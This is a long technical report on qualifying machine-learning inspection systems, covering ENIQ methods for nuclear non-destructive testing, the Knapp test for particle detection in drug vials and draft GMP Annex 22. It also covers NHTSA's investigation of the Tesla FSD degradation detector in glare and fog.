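Nuclear plants in Europe qualify inspections using a common method maintained by the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ). According to *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2007), a qualification generally ends with a statement on whether there is high confidence that the inspection will do what the plant needs. The evidence consists of a practical trial and a technical justification, which explains why the inspection should work.

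ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) adapts this method to learned models. Nobody can derive a network's decisions from the behaviour of sound or light, so the justification relies less on physical reasoning and more on experiments. ENIQ allows several performance measures, including hit-or-miss POD and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), the curve from which AUROC is calculated. The Department of Defense advises against ROC because it ignores flaw size. The department's position is better suited to safety decisions, since AUROC treats a missed 1 mm crack and a missed 10 mm crack alike.

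ENIQ considers four roles for the model: checking a person's finished analysis, alerting a person who still examines everything, choosing the areas a person examines, and working alone. It concludes that all four require qualification. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* leaves responsibility for the result with qualified people and organisations, but a person who examines only the areas the model chooses cannot catch flaws it misses elsewhere.

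*Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* reports that the qualification bodies its researchers met thought the ENIQ framework was flexible enough for machine-learning models. ENIQ (2026) now lists the machine-learning practice in the fifth issue of its general methodology.

### Does POD rise with size for a network?

In ultrasonic testing, a bigger crack usually returns a stronger echo, so there is a physical reason for POD to rise with size. With a network that classifies photographs, POD isn't guaranteed to rise this way. If most of the cracks in its training data were between 1 and 5 mm long, the network may mistake a 40 mm crack that crosses the whole image for the edge of the part. The inspection system SuperADD often fails to detect empty vials and missing pieces of wall plugs, which shows that large defects can be harder to detect than small ones. ASTM notes that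 the ability to detect flaws of one size doesn't guarantee that larger ones will be found.

The usual advice to leave very large cracks out of the test is wrong for a neural network, because it assumes the inspection always finds them, which the tester should check. The problem is worse for the 29-flaw rule, which tests only one flaw size and relies on the same assumption for all larger flaws.

Other factors may also affect detection more than flaw size does. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, detection varied for flaws between 15 and 40 micrometres, largely because the weld bead varied in thickness. For a camera, a crack's width and its contrast with the metal may matter as much as its length. ASTM permits more than one variable in the model, so the tester can add width and contrast, but must measure each on every specimen.

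### Independence, repetition and frozen software

In a Department of Defense example, pooling inspections of four engine disks gave an a90/95 of 3.4 mm, but the individual curves differed so much that the average represented none of them. Accounting for those differences raised a90/95 to 20 mm. The 3.4 mm figure reflects how well the analyst knows the average of these four disks, while the 20 mm figure reflects how bad the next disk could plausibly be. Pooling photographs taken in normal light, glare and shadow creates the same problem, because it gives a precise result for an average light that may never occur.

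Repeating a human inspection is useful because an inspector may miss a crack one day and find it the next, and a POD study has to include that variation. A frozen network gives practically the same answer each time it receives the same file, so a hundred runs provide no more information than one. New photographs of the crack are more useful but, like the 299 photographs of one blade, they still count as a single crack. ENIQ counts the network's consistency as an advantage over human inspectors. Consistency does help in an audit, but it also means that running the network again will not catch a crack it missed, whereas a second inspector might.

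Both guides require the procedure to stay as it was in the test. The Department of Defense allows no change to the procedure's settings without another demonstration, and ENIQ requires suppliers to stop all learning before qualification. ENIQ describes a possible arrangement in which a second copy of the model keeps learning from new inspections but does not affect their results until it has passed its own qualification. This caution is justified because Virkkunen and colleagues found that retraining the same design sometimes failed altogether, depending on the random starting values.

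ASTM (2021) is a guide to software that marks possible defects for an inspector. It excludes learning-based systems and covers only deterministic ones whose code and parameters stay fixed after qualification. A neural network whose parameters the supplier has frozen seems to fit both descriptions, so readers could disagree on whether the guide applies to it.

ENIQ expects the performance in the trial to carry over unaltered to real inspections. This requires the input data to stay the same, as well as the weights. A new lamp, a different exposure time or stronger image compression changes the network's input even if the software version is the same. For a camera system, the plant should therefore treat these settings as part of the qualified procedure and record them with the version number.

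### Test flaws the network has not seen

The Department of Defense warns testers not to let inspectors become familiar with the specimens. The risk is greater with a neural network, which can fit its weights to every crack in its training data, than with a person, who might remember a few of 60. ENIQ therefore replaces the usual open and blind trials with one blind trial, in which no information about the data reaches the model or its developers beforehand. It also suggests counting as worst cases both flaws that are physically hard to detect and flaw types that were rare in training. By the same reasoning, the worst cases for a camera include lighting that was rare in training.

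Test data are blind only the first time they are used. Suppose a supplier submits ten versions of a network, each with a true POD of 90%, to the 29-flaw test. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 38%. The chance could be much higher if the supplier learns which cracks the earlier versions missed. Each attempt should therefore use new flaws, which is expensive because cracked turbine blades and reactor pipes are rare, and the pipes may be radioactive.

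One answer is to manufacture flaws, either by growing a crack through repeated heating and cooling or by cutting a notch with electric sparks. The Department of Defense accepts notches for checking that a scan covers the right area but not for measuring how the system responds to real fatigue cracks. Virtual flaws like those in the ultrasonic study need no new metal, but the network may learn to recognise traces of the editing instead of the crack. To prevent this, Virkkunen and colleagues also copied unflawed sections of the weld to other places, so that signs of copying did not always mean a crack was present.

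Virtual flaws are harder to make for photographs, because the appearance of a crack depends on the light around it. In the shadow example, the concrete surface has a grey level of 180 and the crack 120. If a program copies that difference of 60 levels into a half shadow, where the surface is at 90, the virtual crack ends up at 30. A real crack would be at about 60, so the virtual one is far too easy to find. In glare that has clipped to white, a real crack may leave no trace, but a pasted one would appear as a clear dark line. The program should therefore preserve the ratio between the grey levels of the crack and the surface, and it has to add the crack before it applies the sensor's limit.

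### False calls

POD does not account for false calls, so an inspector who marks every spot on every part has a perfect POD. Inspector 2 in the ultrasonic test had the lowest a90/95 of the three people but made 917 false calls on 200 images, so some of the hits may have been luck. The Department of Defense says a POD estimate is of little use when the false-call rate is unacceptable. It recommends at least three times as many unflawed inspection sites as flawed ones, so at least 180 for 60 flawed sites.

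It also advises at least 100 opportunities for a false call when the false-call rate must be below 1%. That is too few to demonstrate such a rate, which takes 299 independent opportunities without a false call (see the zero-failure table).

Even a fairly low false-call rate creates a lot of review work when flaws are rare. In another of the Department of Defense's examples, 30 of 10,000 parts are defective, and the inspection correctly classifies 90% of the defective parts and 90% of the sound ones. It flags 27 defective parts and 997 sound ones, so fewer than 3% of its alarms are real. If glare doubled the false-call rate, a reviewer would have to examine about 2,000 parts to confirm the same 27, and might start to dismiss alarms too quickly.

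ENIQ suggests watching the false-call rate as an early warning. Sound places far outnumber flaws, so unfamiliar data will probably show up first as extra false calls. This check is easy and worth doing but, like the drift check that Baitieva and colleagues suggest, it misses changes that lower the scores. To catch those, the plant can photograph a few blades with known cracks every day and check that their scores haven't fallen.

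### Lighting rules written for the eye

Standards for human visual inspection contain lighting requirements, and a plant that replaces an inspector with a camera may be tempted to keep them. ISO 17637, which covers welds, requires at least 350 lux at the surface and recommends 500. EN 13018, which covers visual testing in general, specifies 160 lux for overall inspection and 500 for close inspection. Section V of the ASME code requires about 1,000 lux (100 foot-candles) for direct visual examination. ISO 17637 and ASME also require the eye to be within about 60 centimetres of the surface and at an angle of at least 30 degrees to it.

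A light meter measures the light that reaches the surface. The brightness of a pixel also depends on how much of that light the surface reflects towards the lens, the aperture and the exposure time. A camera collects as much light in 10 milliseconds at 500 lux as in 50 milliseconds at 100 lux. But a part moving at 100 mm per second travels 1 mm during the shorter exposure and 5 mm during the longer one, and 5 mm of movement could blur a 2 mm crack beyond recognition. The 100 lux set-up could still work well on a stationary part, even though it breaks all three standards.

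A minimum light level also does not limit how bright the light can be. Brighter light rarely troubles an inspector, whose eyes adapt and who can tilt the part until the reflection moves away, but a fixed camera records the reflection as a white patch. The direction of the light matters too. At the same lux, a lamp at the side makes the edges of a dent or an open crack stand out, while one beside the lens can make them disappear.

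Inspecting turbine blades inside an assembled engine combines these difficulties. The mechanic feeds a borescope, a thin probe with a small camera and a lamp at its tip, through a port in the casing. The lamp sits next to the lens, so a polished surface facing the camera reflects the light straight back. At a distance of a centimetre or two, even a weak lamp provides many times the required lux, but glare or a smear of oil on the tip can still make the image useless.

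The distance also varies from blade to blade. When the tip moves from 10 to 20 mm away, the blade receives roughly a quarter of the light, and a crack covers half as many pixels along its length. If only the length in pixels mattered, a90 would double from 2.1 to 4.2 mm in the earlier example. A single a90/95 for a borescope therefore means little without a stated range of distances, and the tester should include distance as well as crack size in the POD model.

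For a camera, it makes more sense to set the requirement on the image. At the start of each shift, the plant could photograph a reference plate marked with a fine line of known width. It would require that the metal's grey level stays within a set range, that almost no pixels clip, and that the line is darker than its surroundings by several times the sensor noise. It would measure POD at both ends of the permitted grey-level range, as the Department of Defense recommends for any adjustable setting, and at several levels in between, because a network's performance may not change steadily with the light.

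## Particles in drug vials: testing a machine against human inspectors

A vial of medicine may be inspected only once, and the next person to look at it closely may be the nurse who injects the drug. Inspectors look for visible particles such as glass fragments, fibres and crumbs of rubber from the stopper. *Filling the Pharmacopeial Gaps of Visual Inspection*, by Narhi, Bou-Assaf and colleagues, lists unexpected visible particles among the most common causes of drug recalls.

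### Why manufacturers inspect every container

A particle can get into one vial and none of its neighbours, so a sample reveals little about the rest of the batch. If 20 of 20,000 vials contain a particle, a random sample of 315 would include none of those 20 about 73% of the time (0.999³¹⁵).

Regulators therefore want every container inspected. The US rule is in *Visible Particulates in Injections*, a chapter of the US Pharmacopeia (USP), the country's official book of drug standards. The EU rule is in Annex 1 of its good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules, which covers sterile products. *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects* explains that manufacturers often then check a sample of the vials that passed. For a batch of 20,000, the usual sampling table sets the sample at 315 vials and allows up to five with a visible particle. A batch in which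 1% of the vials had visible particles would pass about 90% of the time, so this check mainly catches inspections that went badly wrong.

The US and European pharmacopoeias describe nearly the same reference conditions for human inspection. The inspector first washes and dries the outside of each container, then swirls it gently to avoid making bubbles. The inspector then looks at it without magnification for about 5 seconds against a black background and 5 against a white one. Pale fibres show up best against black, and dark rubber against white. USP requires a minimum of between 2,000 and 3,750 lux at the container, several times what the welding standards require. Washing and gentle swirling remove dirt and bubbles, so the reference conditions are nominal by design.

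One person spending 10 seconds on each vial would need almost 56 hours to inspect 20,000 vials. *Distinguishing bubbles from particles using artificial intelligence (AI)*, an article by the inspection-machine maker WILCO, describes a machine that inspects 600 vials a minute and would finish in 33 minutes.

### The Knapp test, step by step

Before replacing human inspectors with such a machine, a manufacturer has to know how well those inspectors detect particles. People aren't perfectly consistent, even in good light. USP's *Visual Inspection of Injections* describes visual inspection as a probabilistic process in which the chance of detecting a particle depends on the product and on the particle's size, shape, colour and density. In 1980, Knapp and Kushner published a method for measuring this chance for each container. A3P (2023), a French association for sterile drug manufacture, describes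 a version with five inspectors.

1. The manufacturer assembles sound containers and containers with known defects, such as particles of piston seal between 50 and 1,000 micrometres (µm) across.
2. Each of the five inspectors examines the whole set ten times, which gives 50 decisions on every container.
3. The share of decisions that reject a container is its rejection frequency.
4. Containers below 0.3 form the accept zone, those from 0.3 up to 0.7 the grey zone, and those at or above 0.7 the reject zone.
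5. The average rejection frequency in the reject zone is the people's reject zone efficiency.
6. The machine inspects the same set several times. Its average over the containers in the people's reject zone must be at least as high as theirs.

Here is an invented set of ten containers, with ten runs through the machine.

| Container | Contents | Rejected by people (of 50) | Frequency | Zone | Rejected by machine (of 10) |
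|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 0 | 0.00 | Accept | 0 |
| 2 | Clean | 1 | 0.02 | Accept | 0 |
| 3 | Clean, bubbles easily | 4 | 0.08 | Accept | 5 |
| 4 | Clean, scratched glass | 6 | 0.12 | Accept | 8 |
| 5 | Glass, 60 µm | 12 | 0.24 | Accept | 10 |
| 6 | Fibre, 0.5 mm | 24 | 0.48 | Grey | 2 |
| 7 | Rubber, 150 µm | 35 | 0.70 | Reject | 10 |
| 8 | Glass, 200 µm | 40 | 0.80 | Reject | 10 |
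| 9 | Fibre, 2 mm | 45 | 0.90 | Reject | 5 |
| 10 | Metal, 500 µm | 50 | 1.00 | Reject | 10 |

The reject zone consists of containers 7 to 10, so the efficiencies are

people: (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.90 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.85,

machine: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.50 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.875.

The machine passes, although it misses the 2 mm fibre in half of its runs and people miss it only one time in ten. Its perfect results on rubber and glass make up for the missed fibres. A manufacturer can keep such a machine from passing by requiring it to match people on each type of particle.

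The comparison also leaves out false alarms. On the four clean containers, people reject 11 of 200 times (5.5%) and the machine 13 of 40 times (32.5%), nearly always because of bubbles or the scratch. Container 5 holds a real piece of glass, which the machine finds every time, but this adds nothing to the machine's result because people usually overlook the glass. If the manufacturer counts every rejection in the accept zone as a false alarm, finding the glass even lowers the result.

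With so few containers, a single decision by one inspector can change the test result. If one inspector had passed container 7 one more time, its rejection frequency would be 0.68 and it would move to the grey zone. The inspectors' efficiency would then rise to 0.90, the machine's would fall to 0.83, and the machine would fail. A container with a true rejection frequency of exactly 0.70 reaches the reject zone in only about 57% of such tests.

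The human inspectors' score also tends to come out slightly too high. Some containers get into the reject zone partly by luck, and the same lucky decisions then count towards the inspectors' score. An equally good machine would therefore tend to score slightly lower. The manufacturer can avoid this by choosing the zones from half of the human decisions and scoring the inspectors on the other half.

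Repeated runs are more useful with vials than repeated photographs are with a crack, because each spin moves the particle and gives even a frozen network a different image. A speaker at a Parenteral Drug Association conference (PDA, 2024) recommended at least 30 runs and a blind test, though 30 runs of one fibre still count as a single sample.

### Bubbles, droplets and scratches

Inspection machines find particles mostly by their movement. The machine in *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* spins each vial in pulses for 2.5 seconds and then takes 40 images. By then the glass is still but the liquid is turning, so anything that moves between images is probably in the liquid. The machine can ignore scratches because they stay in place. Its operators also recorded empty vials to exclude marks on the glass surface. They set the detection limit at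 100 µm for most particles but at 1 mm for fibres, which is another reason to score fibres separately.

*Intelligent Foreign Particle Inspection Machine for Injection Liquid Examination* (2009) describes an earlier system that uses successive images to remove scratches, embossed symbols and measuring marks, then checks whether the remaining objects follow smooth, continuous paths. The paper reports a correct detection rate of at least about 99.1% and better results than skilled workers. If that rate counts every bottle, including clean ones, it could be high even if the system missed many of the contaminated ones. The same could be true of the accuracy figures for SDNET2018.

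Bubbles are harder to distinguish from particles than scratches are, because bubbles move with the liquid. VITRONIC, another supplier, reports that harmless bubbles, droplets and foam caused more false rejects than a customer would accept, and that conventional image processing could not reduce the number further. Its engineers added a neural network trained on images from earlier inspections.

WILCO compared its machine with human inspectors on a large batch containing artificial defects, similar to a Knapp set. Its conventional software matched the inspectors except at telling particles from bubbles. WILCO says a trained model then improved detection "dramatically", but it sells the machines and gives no figures, so the claim is weak evidence for the size of the gain. The comparison is still useful for identifying the difficulty with bubbles, which VITRONIC's customer also had.

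*Vision Inspection Using Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from the industry association ISPE, describes a different use. A team trained a network on images of freeze-dried vials that existing machines had rejected, so that it could separate true rejects from false ones. Rechecking rejected vials this way can reduce waste, but the network can't find a particle in a vial that the first machine passed, and each real defect it mistakes for a false alarm becomes a miss. The Knapp test should therefore cover the first machine and the network together.

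*HOG-SVM Impurity Detection Method for Chinese Liquor (Baijiu)* applied the same test outside medicine, comparing its learned system with six workers on 600 bottles in six batches. Each batch had 25 bottles with many impurities, 25 with few and 50 chosen at random. The system took about 0.5 seconds per bottle and the workers about 3.2. The heavily contaminated bottles are probably easy for both the system and the workers, so they raise both scores without helping to show which is better. If each worker judged each bottle only once, a bottle's rejection frequency could change only in steps of one sixth, a much coarser measure than 50 decisions provide. Four rejections would put the bottle in the grey zone and five in the reject zone.

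Published results broken down by bubbles, droplets, scratches and glare are hard to find, partly because of the test itself. The manufacturer can put a scratched vial in the test set because the scratch is permanent, but a bubble may burst before the next inspector picks up the vial, so no one can give the bubble a rejection frequency. It makes more sense to run clean vials through the machine many times at production speed and count the rejections. Glare needs a separate test with real particles, because it can hide particles as well as cause false rejections.

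Even then, a prepared set may not predict false alarms well. The PDA speaker reported that false rejects were unexpectedly high in real production, partly because the material differed, and stayed high until the company had collected data from around 30 batches. Glass from a new delivery may have slightly different marks from the glass in the original set.

### From Annex 1 to Annex 22

Under Annex 1, manufacturers must validate that an automated inspection detects known defects and show that it is at least as good as manual inspection. They must also test the machine with representative defects before start-up and at regular intervals during each batch. These rules apply whether or not the inspection uses machine learning.

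A new Annex 22 would add rules for machine learning. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it jointly with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of drug inspectorates. The July 2025 draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, applies to models in "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models that are static (their parameters no longer change) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). Under the draft, generative AI and models that keep learning during use should have no critical role.

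Several of the draft's requirements bear directly on a vial inspector:

| Subject | Requirement in the 2025 draft | Consequence for vials |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | Acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process replaced | The manufacturer must first measure its inspectors |
| Subgroups | Test data from every subgroup, enough in each for adequate statistical confidence | Separate results for fibres, glass and rubber |
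| Independence | No test data in training; a record of when and how often each set was used | A set loses value with each failed attempt |
| Physical objects | No objects from training in the final test, unless their features are independent | New images of the training vials don't count as new vials |
| Generated data | Not recommended; full justification if used | Software-made particles need a strong defence |
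| Uncertainty | Consider an "undecided" result when confidence is very low | A person or a second machine checks the vial |

The subgroup rule would expose the fibre problem in the ten-container example, but the "no decrease" rule might not prevent it. The draft allows different acceptance criteria for different subgroups and does not require the model to match human inspectors in each one, so a manufacturer could argue that 0.875 against 0.85 satisfies the rule. A sentence adding that requirement to the final text could close the gap.

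The test needs a manageable number of containers. If human inspectors reject 85% of the containers in a subgroup's reject zone, the test has to show that the machine misses fewer than 15%. By the zero-failure calculation, this takes 19 independent containers with none missed (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.046). Five particle types would need 95 containers, or 380 under four lighting conditions if the manufacturer used new containers for each condition. These counts treat the 85% as exact, although it is an estimate with its own uncertainty.

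The draft's examples of subgroups include equipment and the type and severity of defects, but not lighting. However, the manufacturer must also describe all common and rare variations in the model's input, which arguably include a dimmer lamp. Under the rules for operation, which apply after approval, manufacturers should monitor performance regularly to detect changes in the system, such as "deterioration or change of a lighting condition". Whether the model is tested under a weak lamp before approval depends on how the manufacturer reads the section on input.

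### No final text yet

Annex 22 was still a draft in autumn 2026. The consultation closed on 7 October 2025, and by February 2026 EMA (2026) had received about 1,300 comments and was revising the text. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the inspectors' work plan called for a final version to be delivered to the Commission by the end of 2026. In June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected publication date.

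The exclusion of adaptive and probabilistic models is the part most likely to change. In its comments, ISPE asked for more flexibility and for alignment with authorities outside Europe. EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. In the programme, *Good manufacturing practice*, it asked experts how the annex could accommodate such models and what evidence, including stress-test results, would justify relying on safeguards around them. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) thinks the ban may not survive.

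Manufacturers would lose little if models that learn during use were kept out of vial inspection. A frozen network that separates bubbles from particles already meets the draft's conditions, and the Knapp test doesn't require a model that learns on the line.

The human benchmark is harder to establish than it may look. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari points out that most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. He also describes a model that rated quality incidents at one site too low because its training data came from another kind of site. Each rating looked plausible to the person approving it, and reviewers found the error only when they compared months of results. People who check rejected vials one at a time could miss a drift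 in the same way.

### What people find hard and what the model finds hard

The human benchmark is worth keeping for learned inspectors because it provides a limit that no one has to invent. But human inspections define the reject zone, so it contains defects that people see easily, and a model may struggle with different ones. SuperADD, the detector tested on MVTec AD 2's vial images, often overlooks empty vials, which anyone would notice. The reverse also happens, as with the 60 µm glass in container 5. A manufacturer should therefore add obvious defects of every kind to the test, including missing liquid, and keep searching for containers that people always reject but the model only just catches. It should report the results for those containers in a separate table, as with any worst-case search.

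The bigger gap is that a Knapp test on a clean machine with new lamps doesn't show how well the same machine will work a year later. Suppose a 500 µm particle differs from its background by 100 grey levels and a 150 µm particle by 30, and the machine detects differences of 25 or more. When the lamp has lost a fifth of its output, the differences fall to 80 and 24, so the machine still finds the large particle but misses the small one.

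Dirt on the camera's window is harder to notice because it stays in the same place in every image. A machine that detects movement removes it along with the scratches and raises no alarm. A small smear may do little harm, because a moving particle will probably appear beside it in some of the 40 images. A film over the bottom of the picture is worse, since heavy glass fragments tend to settle there and may stay hidden behind it in every image.

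The challenge runs in Annex 1 can catch both faults because they test real vials with the machine's actual lamp and window on the day of production, but only if the vials are difficult enough. With the fading lamp, a challenge set with 500 µm particles passes every morning, while one with 150 µm particles fails and prompts someone to change the lamp. At least one heavy particle should lie at the bottom of its vial to check for the film. A failed run puts in doubt every vial inspected since the last successful run, which is up to 72,000 vials if runs are two hours apart and the machine handles 600 vials a minute.

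Challenge runs show that something has changed, but not how far the lamp can fade before the machine performs worse than human inspectors. To find that limit, the manufacturer can repeat the Knapp test with the lamp at its lowest permitted level, with a measured film on the window, and with both. The reject zone and the human benchmark stay as they were in good light, because a dim lamp doesn't justify accepting more particles. Inspecting 200 containers 30 times in each of four conditions, including the normal one, takes 24,000 inspections, or 40 minutes at 600 a minute.

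## Glare, dust and dirty lenses in driver assistance: the Tesla investigation

The operators of a vial machine can check its lamp and window every few hours with vials they know to be bad, but a car on a motorway can't stop for such a test. When low sun hits the windscreen or a lorry raises a cloud of dust, the car has to detect within seconds that its cameras no longer see well enough, and warn the driver. The component that does this is called a degradation detector. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating Tesla's degradation detector since October 2024.

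Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation, FSD relies only on cameras. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and developed the degradation detector as part of that change.

### Two seconds at 70 mph

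A degradation detector can miss a degraded image, or it can recognise one too late for the driver to react. Testers therefore have to measure the detector's delay in seconds as well as its miss rate.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for a breakdown of this delay: how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, how soon after recognition it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages.

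At 70 mph a car covers 31.3 metres per second, or about 63 metres in two seconds. Suppose that a stationary car blocks the lane, that the driver needs 1.5 seconds to start braking, and that the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. To stop, the driver needs

31.3 × 1.5 + 31.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 47 + 70 = 117 metres,

which the car covers in 3.7 seconds.

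| Warning before reaching the stationary car | Distance left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 31 m | 70 mph |
| 2 seconds | 63 m | 62 mph |
| 3 seconds | 94 m | 40 mph |
| 4 seconds | 125 m | No impact |

A two-second warning reduces the impact speed by only 8 mph. A driver who has looked away and takes 2.5 seconds to react would need the warning 4.7 seconds before impact to stop in time. The IEC standard allows a machine guard five seconds to detect a dirty window, and a car at this speed travels 156 metres in that time.

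The detector therefore has to warn the driver when the car enters fog, before any obstacle is visible. If visibility is 100 metres, a driver travelling at 70 mph who first sees the stationary car at that distance is too close to stop in time. With the same reaction time and braking, the driver could stop from at most about 63 mph, or 40 mph if visibility is 50 metres.

The driver also has to notice the warning. In its letter, NHTSA mentions a 2024 update in which Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and asks for the reasons and any safety tests. A driver who is looking at the road could miss a silent yellow message even if it appears on time.

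### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 because of four crash reports. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* says that in one crash a Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian, and that the other three involved Model 3 cars. The reports came in under a standing order that requires manufacturers to report crashes involving driver assistance.

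On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which according to Just Auto is a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. The opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists 3,203,754 vehicles, including later model years, up from about 2.4 million in the preliminary evaluation.

By then the case included nine crashes, one of them fatal. FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports a deadly crash and two others with injuries. NHTSA's summary lists two injury incidents but only one injured person and one death, so the fatal crash is probably one of those two incidents. NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

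NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in similar surroundings in Tesla's answers, but doesn't say how many. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an update to the degradation detector the next day. Tesla later analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update might have affected three of them if it had been installed, but did not claim that it would have prevented them. NHTSA has concerns about both the original detector and the updated version.

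Nine crashes can't show how often the detector fails, because NHTSA selected them for their bad outcomes. If a detector warned in time on 999 of every 1,000 foggy drives, crashes would still occur among the rest. To calculate a crash rate, the agency needs to know how far cars drove under the same conditions. In its July letter, it asks for monthly mileage with FSD engaged but not for mileage in fog or low sun, so even a complete answer would give only an average over mostly clear weather.

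The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. The unlabelled shadows in SDNET2018 posed the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Tesla's position and the photon-counting claim

Tesla's general position, as FOX 29 relays it from Reuters, is that drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary. A careful driver who sees fog can indeed take over without waiting for an alert, but a driver watching FSD hold its lane through haze can't tell whether it has stopped tracking the car ahead. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had degraded the system.

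Tesla has also encouraged drivers to trust the system in bad weather. The July letter includes questions about the accuracy of two posts, one from the company saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one from its chief executive, Elon Musk, saying that it "can operate in all conditions". In an earlier message to Tesla, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, questioned a statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

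In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer from glare. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, which could help in some cases. Suppose a sensor records brightness from 0 to 4,095, with a pale lorry at 3,000 and the sky behind it at 3,400. If the processing turns everything above 2,500 into white, the lorry disappears from the picture, but the raw readings still distinguish it from the sky.

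However, if the sun drives both readings to 4,095, the raw readings have clipped too, so "eliminates" seems too strong a word for what the method does. Raw readings would also do little about dense fog or dust, which block light from the lorry before it reaches the camera. NHTSA wants to know which cars have the capability and, for each crash, whether it would have helped.

### The July 2026 questions

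In several of the letter's 24 requests, NHTSA is in effect asking for stress-test results. It asks for the thresholds of two classifiers, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and for their counts of true and false positives and negatives. It asks how many of the training, validation and test examples represent fog, glare or airborne dust. NHTSA also wants the greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the severity of the conditions stated in physical terms such as visibility range.

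The letter doesn't explicitly ask for separate error counts for each condition. Without them, a low overall miss rate could hide a high one for glare, as it did for low sun in the blade example.

NHTSA also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes reduced true detections as well. A stricter threshold makes the car more pleasant to drive but can make the detector miss more fog.

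The request that attracted most attention concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and wants the messages and test records behind it. Electrek (2026) singled it out, and had earlier said that Tesla removed radar against the advice of its own engineers. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's explanation that cameras had become so good that radar only added noise. The document's damaging-sounding title doesn't show how the system performed in tests.

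Tesla had until 12 August to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes. The answers on error counts, delays and the change to the alert were still due on 12 August.

Outsiders may not learn much from the documents on the investigation's case page. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all 55 were either completely redacted or requests by Tesla for redaction. One of those requests, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), covers the company's data on eight of the incidents.

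The investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The article followed a California crash in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part, so the crash can't yet count as evidence about the degradation detector.

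In November 2026 Tesla began releasing FSD version 15, for which it claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases" and better speed control in bad weather. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla also made driver monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles. If this leads drivers to look away more, they will need earlier warnings.

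The dates, the 2021 design change and Tesla's estimate of three crashes out of nine are on record. NHTSA interprets the crashes it reviewed as showing that the alerts came too late or not at all. The claim that this amounts to a safety defect remains an allegation, and the term "alleged defect" appears in the July letter. Nobody has publicly shown that an earlier warning would have prevented any particular crash.

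### From a triggering condition to a test

In all nine crashes, every camera and computer may have been working as designed. The IEC rules for machine guards fit such cases poorly because they define a failure as the loss of an ability the device once had. ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, was written to address such cases. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns harm caused by a design's limits or by foreseeable misuse when no part is broken.

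A triggering condition in this standard is a feature of a situation that makes the system react dangerously or keeps it from handling foreseeable misuse. Low sun is one if it makes the network stop detecting the car ahead. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers should reduce the number of known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting the system's use, then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They should also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example by driving long distances on public roads or varying scenarios at random in simulation.

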